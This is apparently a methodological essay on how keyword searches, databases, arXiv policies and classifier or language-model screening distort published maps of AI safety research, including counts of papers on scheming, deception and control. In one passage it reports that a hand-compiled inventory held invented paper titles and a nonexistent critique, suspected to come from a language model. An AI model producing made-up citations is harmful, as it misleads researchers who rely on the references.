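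Requiring a general term such as "AI" may make a query miss more papers than any other condition, though it looks the most harmless. Juric and colleagues required "AI" in their query for safe exploration, the problem of letting a system learn by trial and error without catastrophic errors. Researchers on this topic usually call their field "reinforcement learning", and many have no reason to write "AI". The survey that Juric and colleagues cite for the topic, *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, has neither "AI" nor "safe exploration" in its title. Their query for distributional shift, when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, required "artificial intelligence" spelled out in full, either "generalization" or "safety", and the word "distributional", although many authors write "distribution shift". Juric and colleagues found few papers on either topic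 and described both as emerging, but their queries would have found few papers on an established topic too.

### Terms dropped for being too broad

If a second condition doesn't make a term precise enough, map makers often drop the term or, as Juric and colleagues did with verifiability, the whole topic. Toner and Acharya took their robustness terms from DeepMind's description of the field, which names three problems: distributional shift, adversarial inputs and unsafe exploration. They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term across many areas of machine learning.

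Suppose a search has found 5,000 papers, 4,800 of them relevant, for a precision of 96%. A broad term would add 2,000 papers, 600 of them relevant, and a narrow term would add 20 papers, 19 of them relevant. The broad term would lower precision to 5,400 ÷ 7,000, or 77%. A team that requires at least 90% precision will therefore reject the broad term and keep the narrow one, gaining 19 relevant papers but missing 600.

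Setting a precision target biases a keyword search against the research that has most in common with ordinary machine learning, because it rules out broad terms that people outside AI safety also use. The search keeps research with its own vocabulary, such as "wireheading" and "corrigibility". A map built this way makes AI safety look more isolated from the rest of AI than it is.

The choice of search terms can also determine the findings within a topic. Toner and Acharya's three robustness clusters hold 6,154 papers, and the largest, with 4,406, is almost entirely about adversarial examples. They concluded that adversarial examples appeared to be the hottest topic in robustness. That may be true, but they had searched for "adversarial example" and "adversarial learning" after dropping "distributional shift", so their list of candidates could have missed a cluster of thousands of papers on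 distributional shift. They acknowledge that their method still depends heavily on the initial keywords.

Juric and colleagues aimed for 90% precision but tuned their queries only on Scopus. Google Scholar searches much more text and a wider range of documents, so the same queries may be less precise there.

### Words that change

Vocabulary also changes. Juric and colleagues' query for AI ethics included "friendly AI", an early name for advanced AI that benefits humanity, which few researchers use now. Toner and Acharya searched for "scalable supervision", meaning ways to supervise a system when checking all its work would take too much time or money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses that phrase in its abstract but "scalable oversight" in the body, and researchers settled on "oversight". Roytburg and Miller's list has only "scalable oversight". Neither list would find every paper on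 the problem, and a list made in 2022 would find a smaller share each year.

Keyword lists can also miss new terms. Roytburg and Miller's abstract says safety research is concerned with "deceptive or scheming behaviors", where scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers don't want. But "scheming" is not among their printed keywords, and the nearest term is "AI deception". They built the list from surveys, and a word has to spread through research papers before it reaches a survey. Any list made this way will be a year or two behind the field, which is a serious defect when most of the papers come from the last two years.

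A search term can also be newer than the research it describes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that "mechanistic interpretability" became prominent only recently, while related methods have existed since the rise of deep learning, often labeled explainable AI. A search for the newer phrase would miss that earlier work and make the subject look newer than it is.

King and colleagues describe the same thing happening within days. After the Boston bombing, people following #BostonBombings on Twitter missed much of the conversation when residents switched to #BostonStrong and people elsewhere to #PrayForBoston. Researchers don't change terms that fast, but a map covering 2015 to 2025 spans several such switches, and its makers may know only the terms in use when they wrote the query.

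### Five papers and five queries

The table shows whether the titles and abstracts of five well-known papers match the published search terms. Besides the three papers already mentioned, it includes *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which helped establish the method companies later used to train chatbots, and *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024). Each cell gives a matching term, or a dash if there is none.

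| Paper | Azmi and colleagues | Juric and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Toner and Acharya | Roytburg and Miller (printed list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | "AI safety" | "AI safety" | "safety" | "safe exploration" | "AI safety" |
| *Corrigibility* | – | – | "safely" | "corrigibility" | "corrigibility" |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | – | – | – | "human feedback" | "human feedback" |
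| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* | – | – | "alignment" | – | – |
| *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* | – | – | "safety" | – | – |

The paper with "AI Safety" in its title matches all five queries, but none of the other four papers matches more than three. No query matches all five papers. The abstract on scheming contains several near matches to terms on Roytburg and Miller's list, but no exact match. It has "misaligned goals" where the list has "goal misalignment", and "autonomous agent" where the list has "autonomous systems".

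The abstract of "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" shows why a list of safety words will never be complete. The researchers wrote that people need to communicate complex goals to learning systems, and that their method needs feedback on less than 1% of the system's actions. They used no word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", because they described the problem in the terms of their own subfield.

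Recall can't be estimated from five hand-picked papers, and the table checks only whether their wording matches the search terms. Toner and Acharya used their terms to choose clusters, so a paper containing none of the terms could still be in their map. Juric and colleagues searched more than titles and abstracts. The scheming paper came out after three of the five searches, so for those three it shows only how well an older query finds later work.

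### The effect of searching for "robust"

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's query matches four of the five papers in the table, more than any other, and best illustrates how search terms can shape a finding. It requires a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life. The third requirement excludes few papers, because "system" and any word beginning with "model" or "data" satisfy it.

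As printed, this query ought to return tens of thousands of papers. Toner and Acharya counted over 1.9 million AI papers in CSET's clusters by 2021. If only 1% of them used one of the three safety words, the query would return 19,000 papers, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report 2,666. Even allowing for CSET's larger corpus, they probably applied another limit that they don't describe, so readers can't tell which papers it removed.

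The largest of the eight risk groups in the results is noise and outliers. "Robust" is the standard word in statistics and machine learning for methods that handle these problems, so the query was bound to return many papers about them.

The other search terms seem to have affected the results in similar ways. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which words occur together in the abstracts, they found four clusters. One, on safe reinforcement learning, matches "safe", and two others, on noise-resistant classification and adversarial attacks, match "robust". They also found many papers on domain adaptation, which helps a model trained on one kind of data work on another. Researchers in that area often describe this as "aligning" the two sets of data, so the term "align" probably brought in some papers that have nothing to do with human values.

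Adversarial examples dominate robustness research in Toner and Acharya's map, but adversarial attacks rank sixth of the eight risks in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's. The choice of search terms helps explain this gap, though some of it may come from the two teams defining and screening papers differently. Neither ranking can be trusted as a description of the field.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh can reply that their main claim is that a great deal of concrete safety work on present-day systems exists, and that they have a few hundred examples. Those examples would still exist if the search had missed a thousand papers on superintelligence, so low recall can't refute that claim. Only low precision could, if the papers turned out not to be safety research, but two people read them in full and kept only those that stated a need for safe AI.

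This reply works for the claim that such research exists, but they also argue that their findings challenge the association of AI safety primarily with existential risk, which is a claim about proportions. If the query finds 60% of the papers on noisy data and 15% of those on loss of control, the mix in the results will differ greatly from the mix in the field. To support the stronger claim, they would need to estimate recall for each kind of risk, or at least check whether the ranking holds when the query also includes words such as "oversight", "deception" and "corrigibility".

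### Finding the missing terms

People recognise good search terms more easily than they recall them, so King and colleagues designed a method in which a program proposes terms and a person chooses among them. To apply it to AI safety, a team would start with a reference set of, say, 500 papers that it is sure are relevant, and a much larger search set, such as all the papers from several conferences.

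1. The team trains several classifiers to tell the two sets apart by their words.
2. The classifiers then go through the search set. They will mistake some conference papers for reference papers, and these mistakes are the useful part, since they are papers that resemble the known ones.
3. The program compares the words in the mistaken papers with those in the rest of the search set and ranks each word by how well it separates them.
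4. A person reads two ranked lists, one of words to add to the query and one of words to exclude, picks from them, and runs the process again.

The method can find terms that nobody on the team uses, because a paper can be among the mistakes without containing any of the original keywords. King and colleagues started from nicknames that Chinese internet users had invented to discuss a political scandal, and the method found other nicknames designed to get past the censors.

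Researchers tested one fully automatic run of a keyword-selection program on posts about Boston. The reference set had 5,909 posts with the hashtag #bostonbombings but not the word "boston". The search set combined 4,291 posts that had both terms with 9,892 posts about Boston from the days before the attack. The researchers deleted both terms from the text so that the program couldn't use them. The program's top 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words that 43 students had produced between them, and much higher precision. It also made mistakes that a person would have corrected, such as listing the bombers' surname among the words to exclude.

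This test was easier than one on AI safety would be. Nobody was posting about the bombing before it happened, so the two kinds of post were clearly separate, and relevant posts made up about 30% of the search set. When King and colleagues reduced that share to 1%, precision dropped sharply after the first few words. In published maps, safety makes up between 1% and 8% of AI research, and its boundary with ordinary machine learning is blurred. The method should still suggest useful terms, but a person would have to sort through more bad ones.

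Researchers writing systematic reviews, which aim to find every study on a narrow question, can use a free tool called litsearchr. Grames and Stillman explain in *Introduction to litsearchr* that it extracts candidate phrases from a sample of titles and abstracts and adds the keywords that authors and databases have attached to the papers. It then links terms that occur in the same papers into a network and picks out the most important terms. After the user groups these by concept, the tool writes the query. When its developers compared it with the searches in published environmental reviews, it did as well as the originals, found some known relevant papers that reruns of the originals missed, and cut the work from 17 to 34 hours down to under 2.

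The weakness of litsearchr is its starting sample. If the sample comes from a search for "AI safety", the network will contain the words of people who use that label and words that occur near it. It will miss research communities that share no vocabulary with the sample. Starting from several samples gathered in different ways, such as one from a safety workshop and one from a robotics conference, would reduce the problem.

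Language models can also write queries. They should be good at the part people find hardest, thinking of alternative names for a problem, since they can list forty in a few seconds. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023) tested an early version of ChatGPT in *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?* and found that its queries for medical reviews had high precision but lower recall as a result, and recall matters more for a literature map. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. A model working from memory would still miss terms coined after its training, which are also the terms most likely to be missing from surveys. Giving the model recent abstracts and asking which of their terms the query lacks would address both problems.

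## What the databases leave out

Better search terms help only with papers that are in the databases being searched. Medical reviewers usually search several databases because each one has gaps, but that doesn't help them find a study that is missing from all of them.

Where AI safety researchers publish depends on what they study and who employs them, so the documents missing from databases are not a random sample of the field. Leaving them out distorts a map's proportions as well as its total.

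### Forums, company reports and workshops

A lot of AI safety research first appears on arXiv, the largest server for preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of peer review. Some research appears only on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh restricted their database search to mostly peer-reviewed work and acknowledge that this excludes a significant portion of the field. They tried to compensate by following citations from influential preprints, but they don't consider that comprehensive, and they left out the forums.

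AI companies publish much of their testing in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. According to Silva and Oduro, the companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies therefore have a reason to test for these dangers, and they can put the results on their own websites without sending them to a conference. Some research never becomes public. In the *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus, the database behind its maps, ETO warns that companies and armed forces may never write up their work and that it can't tell how much of this unpublished work exists.

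Silva and Oduro's corpus leaves out journals, preprints, industry reports and workshop papers. It also leaves out two kinds of peer-reviewed conference paper. One is the "Findings" papers of the language conferences, which reviewers thought sound but which didn't make the main programme. The other is papers in the datasets and benchmarks tracks. A benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring what a model can do, so leaving out these tracks probably removes a larger share of the research on dangerous capabilities than of the research on, say, interpretability.

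### Records that arrive late or incomplete

ETO's corpus is far larger. It merges five sources, including arXiv and the open database OpenAlex, into more than 280 million records. But 51% of the records have no abstract in any language, so a query can match only their titles. For example, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* matches Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's query only because its abstract contains "safety". With the title alone, it would match none of the five queries compared in the previous section. The problem is probably smaller for recent AI papers than for the corpus as a whole, because arXiv papers come with abstracts.

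Conference proceedings have few missing abstracts. Silva and Oduro dropped only 54 of 69,344 papers for lack of a usable abstract, but 15 of those came from EAAMO, a small conference on equity and access, and made up about one in eight of its papers.

Databases also take time to add new work. ETO warns that its figures for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. Because AI safety is growing quickly, those are also the years with the most papers.

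### Two papers on control in six years

Silva and Oduro's count of papers on catastrophic risk shows how much these omissions can affect a conclusion. Of the 2,182 safety papers they counted, 28 were on catastrophic risk: 14 about scheming and deception, 11 about testing for dangerous capabilities, 2 about control (ways to get useful work safely out of an AI system that may be working against its makers) and 1 about biological risk. They concluded that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output". Later they drop the words "peer-reviewed" and say the 28 papers make up 1.3% of the output of AI safety research.

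One way to check this is to use an inventory compiled by hand from a wider range of sources. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an Arb Research project, covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its compilers went through every arXiv paper on alignment, every Alignment Forum post and a year's worth of Twitter. They collected over 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations, kept about 700, and sorted them by research agenda. The table compares their counts with those of Silva and Oduro and of the 2026 tracker of three machine learning conferences.

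| Topic | Silva and Oduro: ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Tracker: three conferences, 2019–2026 | *Shallow review*: papers and posts, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 9 | 22 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 | 7 on scheming, 13 on deception |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11 | 55 | 34 on capabilities generally, 13 on autonomy, 3 on self-replication |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 | 6, including chemical weapons |
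| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 3 | 5 | No separate entry |

The inventory lists eleven times as many control items from one year as Silva and Oduro found in six years. Much of that gap must exist because the inventory includes preprints and forum posts. Part of it is due to timing, since a 2025 preprint may reach a conference in 2026, and the tracker's count of nine papers covers two conferences from that year.

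Classification also affects the counts. For the four topics where Silva and Oduro found 28 papers, the tracker found 101, although both looked only at conference papers. This is partly because the tracker also covers 2019 and 2026, and 999 of its 2,328 safety papers are from 2026. But Silva and Oduro also divide the subject differently, adding two topics to the tracker's list, evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and auditing (13 papers). The tracker's only category for evaluations is dangerous capabilities, so it probably puts some papers there that Silva and Oduro put elsewhere. Silva and Oduro also count each paper only under its main topic, so a study of a monitor that watches an untrusted AI system might be in their monitoring category (18 papers) and not under control.

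Many researchers work on interpretability or on supervising systems more capable than themselves because they fear losing control of AI. Silva and Oduro count none of that work among the 28. Counting it would give a far higher share from the same papers.

So the 28 papers show only that the main programmes of ten conferences had published very little under these four headings by the end of 2025, not that the field produces almost no such research. Even "peer-reviewed output" is too broad, because journals, Findings papers and the datasets tracks are also peer reviewed. Silva and Oduro list most of these exclusions among their limitations, but the sentence people are likely to repeat is the one about 1.3% of the field's output.

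Their broader point partly holds. If all 28 papers came from 2025, and there are no duplicates among them and the inventory's 48 items on control, scheming, deception and weapons, then adding the 48 to the 1,282 safety papers of 2025 gives 76 out of 1,330, or just under 6%. The true figure could be higher, because the inventory lists only some outputs and company testing is mostly missing. It could also be lower, because a fair comparison would add preprints and posts on every other safety topic to the total. These topics are probably not "almost absent" from safety research, but they may well be a small minority of it.

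### What an inventory can support

The *Shallow review* is good evidence that research exists. If it lists 22 items on control, and the links lead to real work on control, a map that includes only two is missing a lot of research.

The lists are poor evidence of how much effort goes into each agenda. Their compilers spent about two hours on each entry regardless of the agenda's size, so small agendas get more complete lists. They estimate that over 500 full-time staff work on what they call iterative alignment, meaning adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, but they list only 18 research outputs under its two headings, compared with 22 for control. Measuring effort by these lists would make control research look like the larger activity, which is plainly false.

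The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists some items under several agendas, so adding up the entries counts some work more than once. Its website labels the items "papers", although they include blog posts. The compilers call the review shallow partly because they are not specialists in most of what it covers. They also leave out misuse and policy, so the review covers biological risk only where it concerns tests of models.

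Inventories compiled by hand can also contain errors. A commenter from AE Studio, whose research has its own entry, reported that the links to three of its outputs worked but the titles were invented, and that a critique listed beside them did not seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors. It is worth opening an inventory's links before using it to check a map.

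The two kinds of source can also give different impressions of who does the research. The tracker found safety organisations or their funders in the affiliations and acknowledgments of 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. Its makers concluded that most of the growth was coming from outside those organisations and funders, which is true of the three conferences. But their share would also fall if safety organisations had begun to publish more of their work as reports and posts, and conference data alone can't separate the two explanations. The tracker has 51 papers with an Anthropic author over eight years, while the inventory lists 21 outputs from Anthropic for a single year.

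### Research published in Chinese

The ETO *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, which presents ETO's country figures, explains that the almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract. ETO made this choice because Chinese policies had made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. Many journals based in China are therefore missing from its sources, and the almanac leaves out their articles, even those with English abstracts. Earlier versions of the corpus covered these journals better, so a comparison between an older CSET map and a current ETO one could show a decline in Chinese research that reflects only reduced access to the data.

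ETO describes Chinese as the most common language in academic publishing after English, but the second most common title language in its own corpus is Japanese, at 5%. The corpus may therefore be missing many Chinese-language papers.

Leaving out Chinese-language journals could affect the country ranking. ETO's latest table gives the United States 11,829 safety articles and China 12% of the total, or about 6,800. If Chinese-language journals published some 5,000 safety articles in those six years, or about 850 a year, China would roughly match the United States. ETO's data can't show whether they did. Under a narrow definition of safety, 850 a year would be surprising, but ETO's definition includes a lot of work on robustness and monitoring, which makes that number plausible. China's 12% is best read as its share of safety research in English.

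The conference maps have the same limitation, because the ten conferences publish in English. Neither kind of map can show whether Chinese-language research covers different topics.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

A corpus that includes preprints avoids many of these gaps, but its contents depend on arXiv's rules, which became stricter on 1 October 2026, when arXiv began to limit each person to two submissions per calendar month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle authors who use advanced AI tools. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time (Gault,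 2026).

The limit applies across all subjects and counts rejected submissions, according to a summary by the mathematics poster theHigherGeometer (2026), but it does not count papers that a co-author submits. Five people who write together can therefore submit ten papers a month between them. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit this way. The limit will mostly restrict people who write alone and groups in which one person submits every paper.

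The total has kept rising so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Growth over the previous two years averaged about 3% a month. The October figure covers only one month, so it is weak evidence.

The limit could still change which papers reach arXiv. A researcher with three short papers might combine two of them, wait a month, or put one on a forum. Gault reports that arXiv has seen more "salami" papers, several articles cut from one study, so combining papers would make counts a better measure of work done. Moving a paper to a forum would take it out of most corpora. A monthly count of safety preprints could therefore shift in October 2026 even if the amount of research stayed the same.

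Earlier restrictions may matter more for AI safety. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted these types of paper, although moderators used to let them in at their discretion, and ordinary research papers are unaffected. But position papers and research agendas have been unusually important in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is largely an agenda, and a similar paper might now have trouble getting in. Since January 2026 new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Rejected papers also count toward the monthly allowance, so authors have less reason to submit borderline work.

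### The case for a narrow corpus

The flood of preprints is also a good reason to leave them out. If AI tools let the same people write twice as many papers, the preprint count will double even if they do no more research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they focused on peer-reviewed work to ensure quality and rigour, and that reason is stronger now than when they ran their search in 2023. But few definitions of AI safety require peer review. The tracker's three conferences accept only 20–30% of submissions, and a rejected paper about control can still be AI safety research.

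A narrow corpus also avoids counting the same study several times. One experiment might appear as a forum post in January, a preprint in March, a workshop paper in July and a conference paper the next year. ETO tries to merge such duplicates. For example, it treats two records as the same article if they share at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier). One match is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree. But authors often rewrite a paper between versions. The tracker's makers couldn't retrieve the full texts of 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 because the titles had changed too much between submission and the final version. ETO also gives a merged article its earliest year, so a preprint from December 2023 that a conference published in 2024 counts as a 2023 paper in ETO's data and a 2024 paper in Silva and Oduro's.

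The strongest reason to use a narrow corpus is that its total is known. Silva and Oduro can calculate safety's share of accepted papers because they know how many papers the ten conferences accepted each year. Forum posts have no comparable total, since it isn't clear which posts count as research or what total to measure them against. Silva and Oduro plan to add journals and workshops to their corpus. If they report those counts separately, readers can see how much the main conference programmes leave out and still compare results across years.

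## Filters after the search: trained classifiers and language models

Once map makers have chosen a corpus, they can use a model to identify the AI safety papers in it, either after a keyword search or instead of one. The model may be a classifier trained on labelled examples or a language model that follows a written definition. Both can recognise a relevant paper that uses unusual words. But in several published maps, keywords still limit what the model can find, because they determine which papers it classifies or which examples it learns from.

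### Four ways to find AI papers

Researchers at CSET, which runs ETO, measured how much the choice of method matters for AI research as a whole. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, compared four methods:

- a keyword search with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms, such as "deep learning"
- field labels, which a program assigned by comparing each paper's text with Wikipedia articles on academic subjects
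- a classifier that had learned from arXiv's subject tags, which authors choose and volunteer editors check
- citation clusters, counting every paper in a cluster if most of the cluster looked like AI research

They ran all four methods on 72.6 million papers. They also tested the methods on arXiv papers with expert tags and on papers from 13 leading AI conferences. A good method should find nearly all of the conference papers.

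| Method | AI papers found in the full corpus | Recall, conference papers | Recall, arXiv | Precision, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.5 million | 50% | 62% | 79% |
| Field labels | 2.7 million | 44% | 64% | 80% |
| Citation clusters | 1.7 million | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.7 million | 81% | 87% | 89% |

The keywords missed half of the conference papers, although CSET had developed the list over two years and AI has a more settled vocabulary than AI safety. Three of the methods found nearly the same number of papers, but quite different ones. Of the 5 million papers that at least one method picked out, all four picked out only about 595,000.

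The test favoured the classifier, which had been trained on arXiv's tags and on many of the same conference papers. The conference figures are also a little low for every method, because they count every paper as AI research, including a 2013 study of the online black market Silk Road. Neither problem is big enough to explain the keywords' poor results.

A classifier this good needs many expert labels. arXiv has a category for artificial intelligence but none for AI safety, so ETO had to make its own labels.

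### How ETO's classifier works

ETO built its AI safety classifier in these steps:

1. The staff gathered articles that might concern AI safety, partly from conferences and workshops related to the subject. They read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each article as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles and agreed with the first reader on 75%.
2. The staff added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and split the whole set into a development part (15%), a validation part (15%) and a training part (70%).
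3. Using the development part, they wrote rules that vote on whether an article is about safety. An invented example would be "if the abstract contains 'adversarial example', vote yes". ETO kept only rules that were at least 74% precise, which left 83. Of these, 69 look for keywords, text patterns or publication dates, and the other 14 look at which articles have similar wording.
4. The rules voted on the training articles, and software turned the votes into one provisional label per article. Engineers call these weak labels, because no person has checked them.
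5. A simple statistical model learned to predict the weak labels.
6. The staff compared the model's output with their own judgements on the validation part. Precision was 73.1% and recall was 79.8%.

The staff's judgements shaped the rules and were used to score the result, but the classifier learned from the rules, most of which look for words or dates. It can still find articles that match none of the rules. For example, if articles containing "reward hacking" also tend to contain "preferences" and "feedback", it can learn those words too. It has little to learn from when the rules omit a subject's own terms and the subject's articles share few words with the rest of the field. Like any precision target, the 74% threshold also removes broad terms.

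The recall of 79.8% means that the classifier missed about one in five of the articles the staff considered relevant. That is respectable for a subject on which two trained readers disagree a quarter of the time, but true recall is probably lower because some of the test articles came from safety workshops, where papers tend to use the field's standard vocabulary.

The safety classifier also runs only on papers that another classifier has labelled as AI research, and ETO leaves the safety label blank for the rest. If the AI classifier finds 81% to 87% of AI papers, as in Schoeberl and colleagues' tests, and the safety classifier finds 79.8% of the safety papers among those, together they find 65% to 69% of safety papers. This assumes that the AI classifier misses safety papers as often as other AI papers. It may miss more of them, since ETO's definition of safety research includes governance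 and user training, which don't look much like typical AI research.

ETO lists publication year among the clues that helped separate safety research from other work. If some of the rules treat recent articles as more likely to be about safety, part of the growth in ETO's counts comes from those rules. ETO doesn't say how many rules use the year or how they use it.

Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that keyword queries can also become outdated. CSET now uses a language model to identify papers about developing language models, with 88% precision and 100% recall on a hand-labelled sample. ETO does not describe a similar change for AI safety.

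### Keywords first, then a language model

Roytburg and Miller used a language model only after their keywords had cut 102,329 conference papers to 11,831. The model kept 6,442 of those and never received the 90,498 papers the keywords had excluded.

A keyword search followed by a model filter can't have higher recall than the search alone, because the recall rates of the two steps multiply. If the keywords find 70% of the relevant papers and the model keeps 95% of those, overall recall is about 67%. A perfect model would raise it only to 70%.

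Unlike recall, precision can improve after the search, because a later filter can remove irrelevant papers that an earlier one let in. With a perfect model as the last filter, every paper on the final list would be relevant, but 30% of the field would still be missing, and checking the list would not reveal this.

Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand, but all 120 papers had already passed the keyword search, so the check can't show what the keywords missed.

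Roytburg and Miller's earlier test on 225 papers suggests that the keyword search was the weaker step, since it missed 9% of the safety papers and 20% of the ethics papers. They then seem to have run the language model on the same papers, and it misclassified only one. Most of the papers were easy to classify because the relevant ones came from well-known surveys, but that helped the keyword search as much as the model. The model would probably have found more relevant papers if they had run it on all 102,329.

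The results for individual conferences are also strange. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish similar research, so the same keywords should match a similar share of papers at each.

| Conference | Papers | Passed the keywords | Kept by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 (5.8%) | 602 (98% of those) |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 (5.6%) | 406 (90%) |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 (12.8%) | 1,038 (53%) |

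A list that includes words as common as "testing" and "validation" should let through many irrelevant ICLR papers, but the model removed only 11. One possible explanation is that the keyword step searched less text at ICLR and ICML, perhaps only titles. In that case, it would also have missed more relevant papers there. Roytburg and Miller don't discuss the difference.

Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to assign the final labels, even though the model was instructed to label each paper as safety or ethics. A paper that contains both "interpretability" (on the safety list) and "transparency" (on the ethics list) therefore counts as mixed, whichever label the model chose.

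### Reading every abstract

Silva and Oduro avoided the problem by having a cheap model read every abstract and keep the papers it was unsure about. This first pass kept 8,374 of the 69,290 papers (12.1%). In the second pass, a model given about 4,100 words of instructions, including worked borderline cases, removed papers where safety or ethics was only a side note.

Two passes cost about 81% less than giving every paper the long instructions. Cost used to be a good reason to narrow a corpus with keywords first, but it no longer is for a corpus of this size.

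The second pass still receives only the papers that the first one kept, so it can't recover any that the first one dropped. It can't move a paper between classes either. If the model finds that a paper labeled ethics belongs under safety, it records the disagreement but leaves the label unchanged.

Silva and Oduro's test with Gemma covered samples from both passes. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep or drop a paper in the first pass. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89.

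The models' agreement in the second pass was 85%, but kappa was only 0.46 because much of that agreement could be chance. About 77% of papers pass this step, so two models that each passed 77% of papers at random would agree about 65% of the time. Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label. If the models disagree on 15% of the 8,374 papers, the choice of model determines whether about 1,250 of them are in the map.

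One of the two researchers then read every sampled paper where the models disagreed about a label that mattered to the findings. The researcher sided with the original model on 96 of these 131 labels (73%). In the 30 disagreements from the first pass, the researcher sided with Gemma 18 times, and each time the original model had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped. The first pass therefore errs towards keeping papers, as intended.

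### Why agreement is not recall

None of these figures measures recall. Suppose that 100 papers in a corpus of 1,000 are relevant, and that two models find the same 70 and reject everything else. They agree on all 1,000 papers, but each has a recall of 70%. If each model instead finds 90 of the 100 and their errors are unrelated, they will both find about 81, both miss about 1, and disagree on the other 18 or so. The second pair has much higher recall but agrees less often.

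Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, were collecting research on how people interpret each other's gaze. Many papers mention gaze without studying its meaning, so a screener has to judge what each paper is about, much as in AI safety. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same 1,131 titles and abstracts twice, with the same instructions.

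The two runs agreed on 91.7% of the papers. Each found about 83% of the 316 eligible papers, and both runs missed 40 of the same papers. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared only about 9 misses.

A person who read only the 94 papers on which the runs disagreed would have found 29 eligible papers and none of the 40. Silva and Oduro's human check also covered only disagreements, and they acknowledge that it leaves out papers on which both models were wrong. DeepSeek's models and Gemma probably share fewer errors than two runs of one model, though they worked from the same instructions.

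The sample was also small for this purpose. Silva and Oduro's first pass dropped 60,916 papers, and Gemma reclassified 200 of them. If 1 in 100 of the dropped papers were relevant, the map would miss about 600. A sample of 200 would contain about two of those, with a 13% chance of none. The researcher would see any relevant papers in the sample only if Gemma's label differed from the original model's.

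Figalová and colleagues checked eligibility only for papers that at least one of four screeners had kept. They found the 40 missed papers because other screeners, human or Google's Gemini, had kept them, but an eligible paper that all four rejected doesn't count as a miss. So every screener's true recall is probably somewhat lower than they report.

### How well language models screen papers

People who write systematic reviews have tested language models far more thoroughly than the makers of AI safety maps have. Their results vary widely.

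The best results for language-model filters come from medicine. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* presents a system called otto-SR that found 96.7% of the relevant articles, while pairs of human reviewers found 81.7%. It rejected irrelevant articles about as reliably as the humans did. The researchers then used it to redo 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for strict methods. In the typical review it wrongly excluded no studies. People checked every discrepancy between the system and the original reviews, but that check could not catch studies that both had missed.

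Other medical tests found lower or less consistent recall:

- In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, the researchers wrote their instructions to favour recall. Two models found 90–100% of the relevant studies in each of five reviews, and a third found 77–89%.
- In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, recall for the best combinations of model and instructions ranged from 76% to 100%.
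- In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, the researchers tried 515 sets of instructions on four reviews. Average recall was 84%, and it varied a lot.

Results are worse in software engineering, which is closer to AI safety. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested 15 models on papers from 24 published reviews. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the reviewers' decisions. Seven older models averaged 0.347, and eight newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.365. Most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, but the team had earlier found that more reasoning helped very little.

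The models agreed with each other much more than one might expect from this score. Huotala and colleagues point out that this agreement is ambiguous, since models trained on much of the same data may make the same mistakes. The low scores are also partly due to reviewers' mistakes, and to the fact that a title and abstract don't always contain enough information to apply a review's criteria.

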